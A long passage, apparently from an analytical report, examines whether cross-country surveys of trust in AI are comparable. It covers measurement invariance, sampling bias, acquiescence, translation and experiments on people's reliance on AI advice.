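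Full invariance is rare in surveys of many countries, so researchers have several ways of working without it. The simplest is partial invariance, in which they let the intercepts of some questions differ between countries and compare the countries on the rest. In the first example above, letting the intercept differ for the question about the good of the country leaves three questions with no gap, and the researchers correctly conclude that A and B trust AI equally. One common rule is that two questions with equal loadings and intercepts may be enough. Leitgöb and colleagues note that some studies found two insufficient, while a detailed simulation from 2019 found that partial invariance works about as well as newer methods under various conditions.

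Partial invariance depends on most of the questions being sound. If three of the four questions in country B had the extra 0.6 points, the researchers would probably conclude that the fourth was biased, when it is the only accurate one. They would then report that people in country B are 0.75 units more trusting.

With dozens of countries, picking out the individual questions that work differently becomes impractical, so researchers often use a method called alignment. They start from the model in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts, then search for the country averages that make most questions work almost the same way everywhere and limit the differences to a few questions. Like partial invariance, alignment assumes that most questions work the same way in most countries.

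A Bayesian alternative allows every question to differ a little between countries, instead of not at all. It works best when the differences are small, numerous and cancel out. If they are large or systematic, the method pulls an outlying country's figures towards the average and distorts the others. Leitgöb and colleagues accept that researchers must sometimes conclude that a scale isn't comparable.

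### Tests of questionnaires about AI

Four recent studies tested questionnaires about AI in more than one country, but only two of the questionnaires measure trust. *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) covers trust in facial recognition used by the police. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*) developed a scale for trust in systems such as chatbots. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) tested the AIAS-4, a four-statement scale of general attitudes to AI. *Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide* (Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, 2026) covers the most countries. Its questionnaire, the AILRSE-5, measures people's confidence that they can learn to use AI.

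| Scale | Countries | People | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–Computer Trust Scale | Brazil, Estonia, Malaysia, Mongolia, Singapore | 586 | Scores formed in the same way in 3 of 10 pairs of countries |
| Human–AI Trust Scale (Sun and colleagues) | China, United States | 1,426 | Metric, with partial scalar |
| AIAS-4 | Poland, Britain, United States | 1,041 | Partial metric; scalar failed |
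| AILRSE-5 | 12 countries on six continents | 13,796 | Scalar, narrowly |

The AIAS-4 has only four statements, which people rate from 1 to 10 for agreement, so it is easy to see where a comparison goes wrong. Talik and colleagues found that requiring equal intercepts lowered the CFI by about 0.025, more than twice the usual limit, and they advise against comparing the three countries' averages. The table below gives the averages for each statement and two summary rows calculated from them.

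| Statement | Poland | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 |
| AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 |
| I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 |
| AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 |
| Average of all four | 5.46 | 5.48 | 6.16 |
| Average without future use | 5.33 | 5.24 | 5.83 |

Talik and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the statement about humanity, because its loading differed between the countries. They suggest it measures a different attitude from the three statements about a person's own life. But the statement about future use seems at least as much of a problem for comparing averages. Americans score about half a point higher than Poles on the other three statements but 1.3 points higher on this one. Perhaps many Americans expect to use AI because their employers are adopting it, whether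 or not they like it.

Americans remain the most positive when future use is left out, but their lead over Poland falls from about 0.7 points to 0.5. The order of Britain and Poland also reverses, although the two are too close for either order to mean much.

Sun and colleagues took 63 statements from existing trust scales and added nine of their own. After a survey in China and the United States, they cut the list to 22, ranging from "The AI is reliable" to "AI is my close friend". The loadings matched in the two countries, but some of the intercepts didn't, so the researchers had to let those differ. The intercepts did match between men and women. Any comparison of Chinese and American averages on this scale therefore has to rely on the statements whose intercepts match in both countries.

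The study of the Human–Computer Trust Scale used a different procedure, MICOM (measurement invariance of composite models), which is meant for models that treat a score as a weighted sum of answers. Participants watched a two-minute video about police facial recognition in China and London, then answered 11 questions about the technology and three about trusting it. The researchers dropped two of the 11 because they worked badly in some countries.

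MICOM has three steps. Researchers first confirm that they used the same questions and handled the data in the same way in both countries. Next, they calculate everyone's score twice, using weights fitted to each country in turn. If the two sets of scores correlate almost perfectly, the score combines the answers in the same way in both countries. Researchers set the threshold for this correlation by randomly shuffling respondents between the countries 1,000 times and seeing how low it falls by chance. Finally, they compare the average and spread of the scores in each country, and if both match, they can pool the data.

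Only three pairs of countries passed the second step in full: Singapore and Brazil, Singapore and Estonia, and Mongolia and Malaysia. Failures were most common in the questions about trust itself. No pair had equal averages, which the researchers take as a sign that people in different countries probably perceive trust differently. But the averages would also differ if people in some countries trusted facial recognition more.

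Even the three successful pairs met a weaker condition than scalar invariance. If every Estonian answered one question 0.6 points higher for a reason unrelated to trust, the correlation in the second step would not change, and the extra points would appear as higher trust in the last step. Each country's sample also had only 107 to 133 volunteers, so the procedure could easily have missed real differences in the weights.

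The AILRSE-5 is the only one of the four scales to reach full scalar invariance. Requiring equal intercepts across 12 countries lowered the CFI by 0.009, just inside the limit. However, the RMSEA was 0.109 even without equality constraints, slightly above the researchers' limit of 0.10. They considered this acceptable given the large sample and their estimation method.

The wording probably helped. All five statements begin "I'm confident in my ability to" and go on to things like understanding AI or learning to use it, which leaves translators little room to make one stand out. But because the statements are so similar, anything that distorts the answer to one will probably distort all five, and the test can't detect that kind of error. Oksanen and colleagues report average totals from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil, on a scale from 5 to 35. Scalar invariance is compatible with Brazilians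 being much more confident than the Japanese, but also with the Japanese being more reluctant to call themselves confident.

### Trust in scientists across 68 countries

These studies of AI cover at most 12 countries, while the Melbourne survey ranks 47. The best evidence on how reliable a long ranking is comes from research on trust in scientists. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) reanalyses a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and territories that Cologna and colleagues published in 2025. The survey had 12 questions, three each on whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open.

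Requiring equal loadings across countries lowered the CFI only slightly, from 0.956 to 0.950. Requiring equal intercepts as well lowered it by a further 0.029, almost three times the limit. Scalar invariance still failed, with a drop of 0.020, when Yang and Ma kept only the 24 countries where the basic model fitted best, so a few unusual countries were not the cause. They then tried partial invariance, but the estimation did not reach a stable solution.

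Yang and Ma could align the questions on good intentions and openness, but in their main analysis they could not align those on competence and honesty. They therefore built a corrected score from the six aligned questions and compared it with the original score from all 12.

The two rankings were very similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.971, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 62 of the 68 countries changed places. The typical country moved three places, and one moved 15. The rankings mostly agree on which countries are near the top or bottom, but the order of countries only a few places apart, such as 20th and 23rd, can change with the method.

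Most of this movement came from dropping six questions, which changed the qualities that counted as trustworthiness, rather than from the statistical alignment. Yang and Ma also ranked the countries on the remaining six questions without alignment, and 62 countries again changed places compared with the original. The aligned and unaligned six-question rankings agreed much more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.995, and only 36 countries changed places between them, typically by one place.

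The correction covers only the questions for which alignment succeeded, and it looks harmless for those. Alignment failed for the questions about honesty in every version of the analysis, and nobody knows how the ranking would change if they could be corrected too.

The original study also found that people with populist attitudes to science trusted scientists less, but this link was no longer significant with the aligned score. The unaligned six-question score gave much the same estimate as the aligned one, so the main reason was probably again the loss of the questions on competence and honesty. Studies that link trust in AI to careless behaviour could face the same problem, since the link may depend on whether the trust score is mostly about competence or good intentions.

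### Whether comparisons need invariance at all

Some researchers think that requiring invariance does more harm than good. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance? An overstated problem with misconceived causes*, argue that invariance often fails for arithmetic reasons unrelated to how people understand the questions. They also report that these failures don't affect how country scores relate to other variables.

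Answers can vary less in countries with extreme averages. On a scale from 1 to 7, the largest possible variance for a group with average *m* is (7 − *m*)(*m* − 1). The standard deviation can be as high as 3 if the average is 4, but only about 1.7 if the average is 6.5, because almost everyone then has to answer 6 or 7. Answers that barely vary can't be strongly related to one another in the usual way, so the model fits badly in that country even if everyone understands the questions.

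This argument is weaker for trust in AI. The standard deviation could be as high as 2.9 at Finland's average of 3.2, and as high as 2.7 at Nigeria's 5.3. Neither average is close enough to the end of the scale to limit the spread of scores much, so a failure of invariance between the two countries would more likely have some other cause.

Kusano, Napier and Jost (2025) argue in *The mismeasure of culture* that invariance testing may remove the differences that researchers who compare cultures want to study. Psychologists developed the method partly to make intelligence tests and selection exams fair to individuals from different groups. In that setting, group differences unrelated to ability are a nuisance to remove.

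Kusano and his co-authors tested this with a questionnaire that asked people in 30 countries whether their society is fair. Scalar invariance, the usual statistical condition for comparing averages between countries, held only among countries with varied opinions, such as Britain, Denmark and Russia. The model fitted worst where most people agreed that the system was unfair, as in Serbia and Lebanon. Alignment, a statistical correction for differences in how countries respond to the questions, shrank the standard deviation of the country averages from 0.70 to 0.14 and moved Greece, Serbia and Turkey above India. The uncorrected scores correlated at 0.60 with the World Bank's ratings of how well countries are governed, and the aligned scores correlated less strongly. They conclude that the correction had removed real information.

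The example is a good warning against automatic correction, but it is weaker evidence against alignment than it seems. Alignment assumes that most questions work the same way in most countries, and the usual limit is that 25% of the loadings and intercepts may differ between countries. Here about 52% differed, so a careful user would have rejected the result, as Yang and Ma did when they discarded half of their questions.

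Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues defend invariance testing in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022), a reply to Welzel's team. The two sides disagree partly about what a score is. In the usual model, an attitude causes the answers, so the answers should rise and fall together. Welzel's team treats the answers as components that make up the score, as spending on food and rent makes up a household's budget. Components needn't be related, so on this view a lack of invariance is not a serious problem. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel's team gives too little theoretical reason for this view and ignores the difficulty of validating a scale built that way.

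A general willingness to trust AI may lead people both to rely on its answers and to share their data with it. Or these may be separate choices that a survey adds together, since someone can rely on a chatbot's cooking advice and refuse to tell it anything personal. If they are separate, an average score is still usable, but two countries with the same score could face quite different risks.

Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, take a position between the two camps. They agree that invariance alone should not decide whether a comparison is allowed, and that researchers should ask what a failure of invariance means. But they question using correlations with outside measures, such as the governance ratings, as a substitute. Their doubt is reasonable, because the way people tend to answer surveys can also correlate with outside measures. Suppose that people in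 poorer countries tend to agree with whatever a survey says. Their AI trust scores would then be higher, and would correlate with national income even if trust were the same everywhere.

Trust scores for AI are also harder to check against outside measures than trust scores for government. Norris compared trust in government with experts' ratings of institutions, but nobody has rated how well AI works for people in each country.

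*Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) proposes that invariance is valuable but not necessary for every comparison of country scores. That seems right for trust in AI, provided that researchers ask how large an error it would take to overturn each claim.

### How much error the AI rankings could bear

Trust is 2.1 points higher in Nigeria than in Finland on a seven-point scale that averages four questions. One faulty question could not produce this gap, because its score would have to be 8.4 points higher in Nigeria, and answers can differ by at most six points. Two faulty questions would each have to score 4.2 points higher, which is very unlikely. Only something that raises most of the answers at once, by about two points, could explain the whole gap.

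The middle of the ranking is much less reliable. If the averages of the 47 countries were spread evenly between 3.2 and 5.3, neighbouring countries would be less than 0.05 points apart, and the false gap of 0.15 in the example above would move a country by about three places. The real averages are probably closer together in the middle, so the same error would move a country further there. A study that divides countries into high-trust and low-trust halves could easily put some in the wrong half.

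Most of the other well-known figures can't be tested for invariance. Pew, Ipsos and Gallup get their headline results from single questions, such as whether a person is more concerned or more excited about AI. Factor analysis works by comparing several questions about the same attitude. With only one, researchers can't separate a country's attitude from its intercept. These surveys are still useful for finding large differences and patterns that recur across differently worded questions, but small gaps between countries are weak evidence of a real difference in attitude.

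Changes in scores within one country are easier to trust, because the language and most answering habits stay the same. Oksanen and colleagues tested this in Finland by giving the AILRSE-5 to a sample of workers in late 2024 and again in early 2025. The scale fit equally well at every level of invariance, including strict invariance, with a CFI of 0.994. It also reached strict invariance across five separate Finnish samples, but not across the 12 countries. So a rise in Indians' nervousness about AI from one year to the next is better evidence of a real change than an equally large gap between India and Finland is of a real difference.

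## How samples, answer habits and question wording shift the scores

Tests for measurement invariance use only the answers a survey collected. Researchers can't tell from those answers who never took the survey, who agreed out of politeness, what people took "AI" to mean or who was afraid to be honest. Several of these distortions raise or lower all of a country's answers at once, so a scale can pass the test despite them.

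### Who takes the survey

In the Melbourne survey, 87% of respondents in India, 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria had a university degree, compared with 35% in Finland and 31% in Germany.

Gillespie and colleagues recruited people through online panels, which are groups who have signed up to answer surveys, and this skewed some of the samples. They matched each country's sample to official statistics on age, gender and region, but not on education. In most advanced economies the share of graduates was about right anyway. Samples from emerging economies had too many graduates, and those from Nigeria, Egypt and China also had too many city dwellers.

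People who are younger, richer or university-educated report more trust in AI, so over-representing them probably raises the scores of emerging economies. The differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education, but those controls only compare people who joined a panel. A Nigerian farmer without a degree who answers online surveys may have more in common with a graduate in Lagos than with a neighbour who has no smartphone, and no adjustment can show what the neighbour thinks.

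How far a panel's score could be from the national figure depends on how much of the population the panel can reach. If only 30% of a country's adults resemble the people on its panel, and 79% of those are willing to trust AI, they make up 24% of all adults. The other 70% could in principle be all unwilling or all willing, so the national figure could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. If 95% of adults resemble the panel and 25% of those are willing to trust AI, the range is only 24% to 29%. The 30% and 95% shares are invented, but they show why the Finnish score is much more reliable than the Nigerian one.

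Survey panels can give a badly misleading picture of AI use. In the Melbourne survey, people in emerging economies use AI more than people in advanced ones. Microsoft's estimates for the whole working-age population, reported in The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), show the reverse. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) gives figures for individual countries.

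| | Use AI at least every few months (Gillespie and colleagues, late 2024) | Used generative AI (Microsoft, early 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Richer countries | 58% | 27.5% |
| Poorer countries | 80% | 15.4% |
| United States | 53% | 31.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | 91% | 70.1% |

The two columns don't measure quite the same thing. The Melbourne survey covers all AI tools, and Microsoft's developing countries include many that are poorer than the survey's 17 emerging economies. But the survey figure is about twice Microsoft's for richer countries and five times Microsoft's for poorer ones, even though Microsoft's estimates are more than a year newer. Stanford HAI also notes that the survey's pattern contrasts with population-wide data, in which AI adoption rises with national income.

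The Ipsos surveys are online too. In *71% Indians Say AI’s Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026), the chief executive of Ipsos' Indian branch says its results reflect a higher socio-economic class and a more urban view.

Online panels seem to distort measures of attitudes to AI less than measures of its use, at least in the broad order of countries. Pew Research Center drew nationally representative samples in 2025, interviewing people face to face in countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria and by telephone in most rich ones. India and Nigeria were still among the least concerned about AI and the United States among the most, Economics Observatory reports. The interview method doesn't explain this order, because the other two least concerned countries were South Korea, where Pew used the telephone, and Israel, where it interviewed in person. Online panels therefore cast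 more doubt on the size of the gap between rich and poor countries than on its direction.

Survey results can leave people out even when the sample is well drawn. Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup asks about attitudes to AI only if a respondent has heard of it. This is sensible, but in a country where few people have heard of AI, the results describe only a small part of the population.

### Agreeing and sitting in the middle

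One suggested reason for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with any statement, is that people don't like to contradict whoever wrote the questionnaire. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by Jon Krosnick, an American survey researcher, that the effect is around 10%. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists a related habit, giving any acceptable answer to save effort. Both habits are probably strongest among people without a settled opinion, and many people have none about AI. The OECD found so many neutral and "don't know" answers about AI in public services that it suspects people lack the information or experience to judge.

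People's tendency to agree with survey statements distorts a ranking of countries only when it is stronger in some countries than in others. Anne-Wil Harzing's *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (2006) compared 26 countries and found large differences in how readily people agreed and how often they chose the ends of a scale. Both habits varied with national traits such as acceptance of hierarchy.

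People in some countries tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, found that Japanese and Taiwanese students chose the midpoint more often than American and Canadian students, and that the Americans chose extreme answers most often. These habits had little effect on comparisons of the countries' averages.

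Answer habits can matter a lot when pollsters report the share of people above a cut-off, as the Melbourne survey does. Take a country where 40% of people lean towards trusting AI and answer 5 on the seven-point scale, 30% are neutral and answer 4, and 30% lean towards distrust and answer 3. The average is 4.1, and 40% count as trusting. In a second country people hold the same opinions, but half of those who lean either way answer 4 instead. The average barely moves, to 4.05, but the share who count as trusting falls to 20%. Japan's low percentages for trust in AI could partly reflect this habit of choosing the midpoint, so averages are safer to compare.

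Gillespie and colleagues removed respondents who finished suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. This filters out careless people, but not those who read every question and agree with it out of politeness.

Their data allow a rough test of how much the habit of agreeing affects the scores, because they asked about both the benefits and the risks of AI. A person who scores high on both may hold both views or may just tend to agree. The first two columns of figures below are average scores out of 5.

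| Country | Benefits | Risks | Lead over Finland on benefits | Part of the lead that habit could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.55 |
| India | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Colombia | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| China | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Finland | 2.8 | 3.4 | | |

The last column is calculated as if benefits and risks were exact opposites, so anything that raises both scores counts as a habit of agreeing. Nigeria's two scores average 3.65 and Finland's 3.1, so 0.55 points of Nigeria's lead are attributed to habit and the other 0.75 to a real difference of opinion. This probably overstates the effect of habit, since many people do see both large benefits and large risks. On these figures, habit could account for about two thirds of Colombia's lead over Finland, less than half of Nigeria's and only a third of China's.

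### Subtracting the habit

Two Ipsos questions allow a more direct correction for the habit of agreeing. Ipsos asks whether respondents trust AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group, and whether they trust people not to. The wording is nearly identical, so the habit should raise both answers.

In 2026 India tied for first place on the AI question, with 80% agreeing. But about as many Indians agreed that they trust people not to discriminate, and subtracting that share from the AI share leaves about −1 percentage point. The same subtraction gives about +14 points in Japan and +26 in Brazil. This moves India from the top of the ranking to well below Japan, which usually appears among the countries most reluctant to trust AI.

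The correction rests on a simple model. Let *t* be the share of people who really trust AI to be fair, *p* the share who really trust people to be fair, and *a* the extra agreement that comes from habit. Then:

AI answer − people answer = (*t* + *a*) − (*p* + *a*) = *t* − *p*

The habit cancels only if it adds the same amount to both answers. Even then, the result does not measure trust in AI alone, because it still depends on *p*. If half the people in each of two countries trust AI to be fair, but 50% trust people in the first and 24% in the second, the corrected scores are 0 and +26. Brazil's high score may therefore come mostly from a low opinion of other Brazilians, which would fit with how few Brazilians trust strangers.

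Agreement also can't exceed 100%, so if 81% of Indians agree about people, agreement about AI can be at most 19 points higher. India could not have matched Brazil's 26-point gap, whatever Indians think of AI.

The corrected score shows whether people think AI is fairer than humans, not how far they trust it. It still helps in interpreting high scores for AI. Indians give AI 80%, but they give people about the same score, so the 80% does not show unusual confidence in AI.

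### What people think the question means

Gallup tested its AI questions before using them around the world. In November and December 2025, local interviewers asked 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain what they thought each draft question meant and how they reached their answers. Lau and Nugroho report that most took "AI" to mean chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and business software that makes predictions, and that some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT".

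Gallup tried a general definition, that AI enables computers to do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people more than it helped them. Gallup replaced it with a list of common uses, such as writing text and answering questions, and the names of tools familiar in each country.

The Melbourne survey defines AI abstractly, as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Gillespie and colleagues then gave examples, and most respondents also read a description of one particular application, which should have made the definition more concrete. But respondents could still have had different applications in mind. If Nigerians mostly think of chatbots and Finns of cancer scans or welfare-office software, part of the gap between their scores comes from rating different kinds of AI.

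Gallup's interviews also showed that people don't like choosing between hope and worry. One Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. Others distinguished their own prospects from other people's, or AI today from AI in the future. A British participant was not worried personally, but did worry about jobs for people early in their careers. Gallup therefore dropped the choice and now asks separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness, sadness and worry.

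The answer options probably add to the difference between Gallup's results and Pew's, because someone with mixed feelings can answer yes to both of Gallup's questions but would probably choose Pew's middle answer. A weakness of yes-or-no questions is that they make it easy to agree.

"Trust" is even harder to translate than "AI". People's answers depend on what they are asked to trust a system with. In the Melbourne survey, 57% were willing to share information with healthcare AI but only 48% were willing to rely on its output. Gillespie and colleagues think this is because patients are used to telling hospitals about themselves. A translation of "trust" that suggests sharing information more than relying on output, or the reverse, would shift a country's score.

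The standard precaution is back-translation. One translator translates the English question into, say, Finnish, and a second translates it back into English. The researchers compare the two English versions and rework anything that has changed. Gillespie and colleagues did this in every language, with separate professional translators.

Back-translation catches plain mistakes but not differences of range or tone. English has both "trust" and "confidence", while French *confiance*, Spanish *confianza* and German *Vertrauen* each cover both. A translator can correctly turn *confianza* back into "trust", though a Spanish speaker may have been thinking of confidence that the product works. Japanese has two words where English can use "trust": *shinrai* is close to trust in someone's character or ability, while *anshin* is the ease of mind that comes from knowing nothing will go wrong. The social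 psychologist Toshio Yamagishi built much of his work on this difference, arguing that Japanese society relies more on assurance than on trust in strangers. A Japanese respondent might have a fair amount of *shinrai* in a chatbot without ever feeling *anshin* about it.

Translation can also change the strength of the answer options. The Melbourne results count people as trusting if they answer "somewhat willing" or higher, so a Finnish or Turkish phrase that sounds a little stronger than the English would lead some people to choose a lower answer and be counted as not trusting. Respondents to the Melbourne survey could also choose to answer in English, and Harzing found that people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English than to the same questionnaires in their native language.

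### Whether people feel free to be honest

Norris suspected that fear inflates some of the trust in government that people report in closed societies. Researchers check this with list experiments, which let people answer a sensitive question without revealing their individual answers.

The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. The second sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the national government". If the first group's average is 1.9 and the second's is 2.5, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% of people trust the government, though the researchers can't tell which ones. They can then compare the 60% with the share who say they trust the government when asked directly.

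The results differ between countries. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, ran such experiments in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within ten percentage points of the figure from direct questioning. They concluded that his high ratings were mostly genuine at the time. But Robinson and Tannenberg (2019), in *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States*, found that Chinese respondents to an online survey overstated their support for the regime by roughly 25 percentage points on each of four standard questions.

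List experiments are imprecise because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a ten-point difference could be due to chance. People also seem to undercount when a list is longer. Frye and colleagues tested this with statements that nobody had reason to hide and found signs of a small downward error, which would make honest people look as if they were exaggerating. Some of the Chinese gap could have the same cause, though 25 points is a lot to explain that way.

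These experiments concern governments and leaders, and opinions of AI are usually less dangerous to express. Fear is most likely to distort answers to questions about the state, such as whether current AI laws are adequate. Chinese respondents rate their country's safeguards at 5.2 out of 7, while Americans rate theirs at 3.4. Fear could have raised the Chinese score, but Indians give their own safeguards 5.3 and Nigerians 5.2, and people in both countries can criticise the government much more freely. Fear is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that scores in emerging economies are high. Some people in China may also feel that doubting AI is disloyal, because the government has made it a national priority. Nobody seems to have tested this with a list experiment.

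### Vignettes and behaviour

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. A vignette about trust in AI might read: "Maria feels ill. She asks a chatbot which medicine to take and takes it without asking anyone else. How willing is Maria to trust AI?" A Nigerian who gives Maria 7 and herself 5 is less trusting than Maria. A Finn who gives both Maria and himself 4 is as trusting as Maria, and so more trusting than the Nigerian, although his score is lower.

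The political scientist Gary King and his colleagues introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004). They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese claimed more say than the Mexicans, although Mexico had recently held competitive elections and China had not. But more than 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of an imaginary man who suffered in silence because he had no influence. After they corrected for how each public used the scale, King and his colleagues found that Mexicans had more say than the Chinese.

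The correction works only if people rate themselves and the imaginary person by the same standard, and if everyone understands the description in the same way. The first condition fails if people are modest about themselves and generous to others. The second is hard to meet in questions about AI, since Maria looks reckless to a reader who lives near a doctor and sensible to one who lives a day's journey from the nearest clinic. Covering the whole scale takes several vignettes, which makes a survey longer and more expensive, and none of the main international surveys of opinion on AI seems to use them. Vignettes also don't correct for an unrepresentative sample.

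Researchers can avoid the rating scale by watching what people do. They could give people in several countries the same quiz and an AI assistant with a known error rate, pay for correct answers and count how often people take the assistant's advice. They would not have to translate the word "trust", and people who agreed with the assistant only to be polite would earn less when it was wrong.

But the same payment is worth more in Lagos than in Helsinki, and the assistant may make more mistakes in Yoruba than in Finnish, so people with equal trust could still behave differently. Someone who accepts help with a quiz may refuse to upload medical records. Use is also a poor sign of trust when people feel they have little choice. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 67% of Indians said they use AI tools even when they don't fully trust them. Most of these experiments also recruit volunteers, often online,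 so who takes part is again a problem.

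## Whether people who trust AI more see less risk and check less

On the pessimistic view, people who trust AI more see less danger in it and check its work less. Researchers have tested parts of this on individuals, using tasks such as identifying aircraft, answering quiz questions or playing for small sums of money. People who trust AI more seem somewhat more willing to follow its advice, but the trust they report only roughly predicts what they do.

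### What people say about checking

In Ipsos's 2026 survey, 63% of people in India and 52% in China agreed with the statement "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work", compared with 15% in both Germany and Canada. These figures suggest that people in the countries with the most reported trust in AI are also the least likely to check its work.

The wording of the question produces part of that result. People who agree are saying both that they trust AI tools and that they don't check them. Someone who trusts a tool and checks it anyway has to disagree, and so does someone who distrusts it but is too busy to check, so we can't tell from the answers whether people who trust AI check less than others. The 85% of Germans who didn't agree may include many who don't check.

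The 63% Indian figure for not checking is also hard to reconcile with the 67% of Indians who told Ipsos that they use even AI tools they don't fully trust. If Ipsos put both statements to the same people, at least 30% must have agreed with both. Some of them may trust a translation app and doubt a chatbot, but others were probably just inclined to agree. Subtracting 30 points from the Indian figure would leave 33%, still more than twice the German one.

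People who use AI tools they distrust could be the most careful users, since they have a reason to check the output, or they could have no alternative and no way to check it. Ipsos' question doesn't distinguish between these groups, so finding out whether they check takes an experiment.

### Following advice in nine countries

The largest international experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), studied automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. It included about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain.

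Participants looked at pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones. In most of the real rounds, they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an algorithm, whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

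Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. This understates how readily they followed advice that contradicted them, because they had no reason to change an answer that the advice agreed with. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so the advice would have contradicted them in about half of the real rounds. If they changed their answers only in those rounds, they followed the contradicting advice almost half the time.

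Giving way to the algorithm wasn't necessarily careless, though. Someone who can hardly tell the aircraft apart loses little by following an adviser, and the participants couldn't know how often the advice was wrong. Those who did best in the practice rounds gave way 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn also measured trust in AI, using agreement with statements such as "I find artificial intelligence sinister". The least trusting people were the least likely to follow the algorithm. But more trusting people also paid more attention to whether the algorithm had been tested. They followed the extensively tested algorithm substantially more often than the untested one, while testing made little difference to people with below-average trust.

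The statistical models in the study are less clear than its graphs. The coefficient for attitudes to AI is negative in all four models that include it, but significant at the 5% level in only one. Horowitz and Kahn don't specify whether a high score means a positive or a negative attitude. If it means a positive one, people who liked AI followed it slightly less. The experiment therefore links stated trust to behaviour at the low end of the scale, but the link is uncertain beyond that.

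People who had heard least about AI changed their answers about 19% of the time when an algorithm advised them, compared with 29% for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about a technology, and that people learn its limits as they find out more.

The study can't show whether Swedes follow algorithms more than Chinese people do, because its models used country only as a control. A successor, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compares people at the US Military Academy with the American public. The military group had better calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias, which suggests that training can reduce this bias. However, reducing automation bias did not automatically reduce the opposite fault of rejecting good algorithms. Careful operators also can't prevent every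 failure, because senior officers may adopt a flawed system.

### Reliance in different languages

People also rely on AI differently depending on the language it uses. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested three groups of 45 people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, such as what the capital of Kiribati is. Each question came with the beginning of an AI's reply. Some replies sounded certain and others began with a phrase like "I think it's". Participants chose either to rely on the reply or to look up the answer themselves.

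The researchers then estimated how often people would be misled. They multiplied the share of confident replies that people relied on by the share of a model's confident answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

| Language | People relied on a confident reply | GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong | Misled by GPT-4o | Misled by Llama 3.1 8B |
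|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% | 55% |

Models hedge more in Japanese, as Japanese speakers do. In GPT-4o's Japanese answers, 59% of the phrases expressing certainty or doubt were weak ones. Still, the bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English, presumably because they took the hedging as ordinary politeness. Someone who tested a chatbot only in English would underestimate the risk that Japanese readers rely on it too much.

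The same people behaved differently in two languages, and a fixed national level of trust can't explain why. The Japanese result is also the opposite of what one would expect from surveys, where Japan usually appears among the countries most reluctant to trust AI. But 45 people who speak advanced English and take paid studies online are a poor sample of Japan's population.

Relying on 79% of confident replies may not be excessive either. GPT-4o's confident answers in Japanese were right 85% of the time, so a busy person might reasonably accept them when little depends on the answer. The smaller model's confident Japanese answers were wrong 70% of the time, and relying on those would be a serious mistake. Participants saw only the opening words of a reply, so they couldn't have told the two models apart. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones make fewer errors, but the difference between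 the last two columns shows that a model's quality can matter far more than its users' caution.

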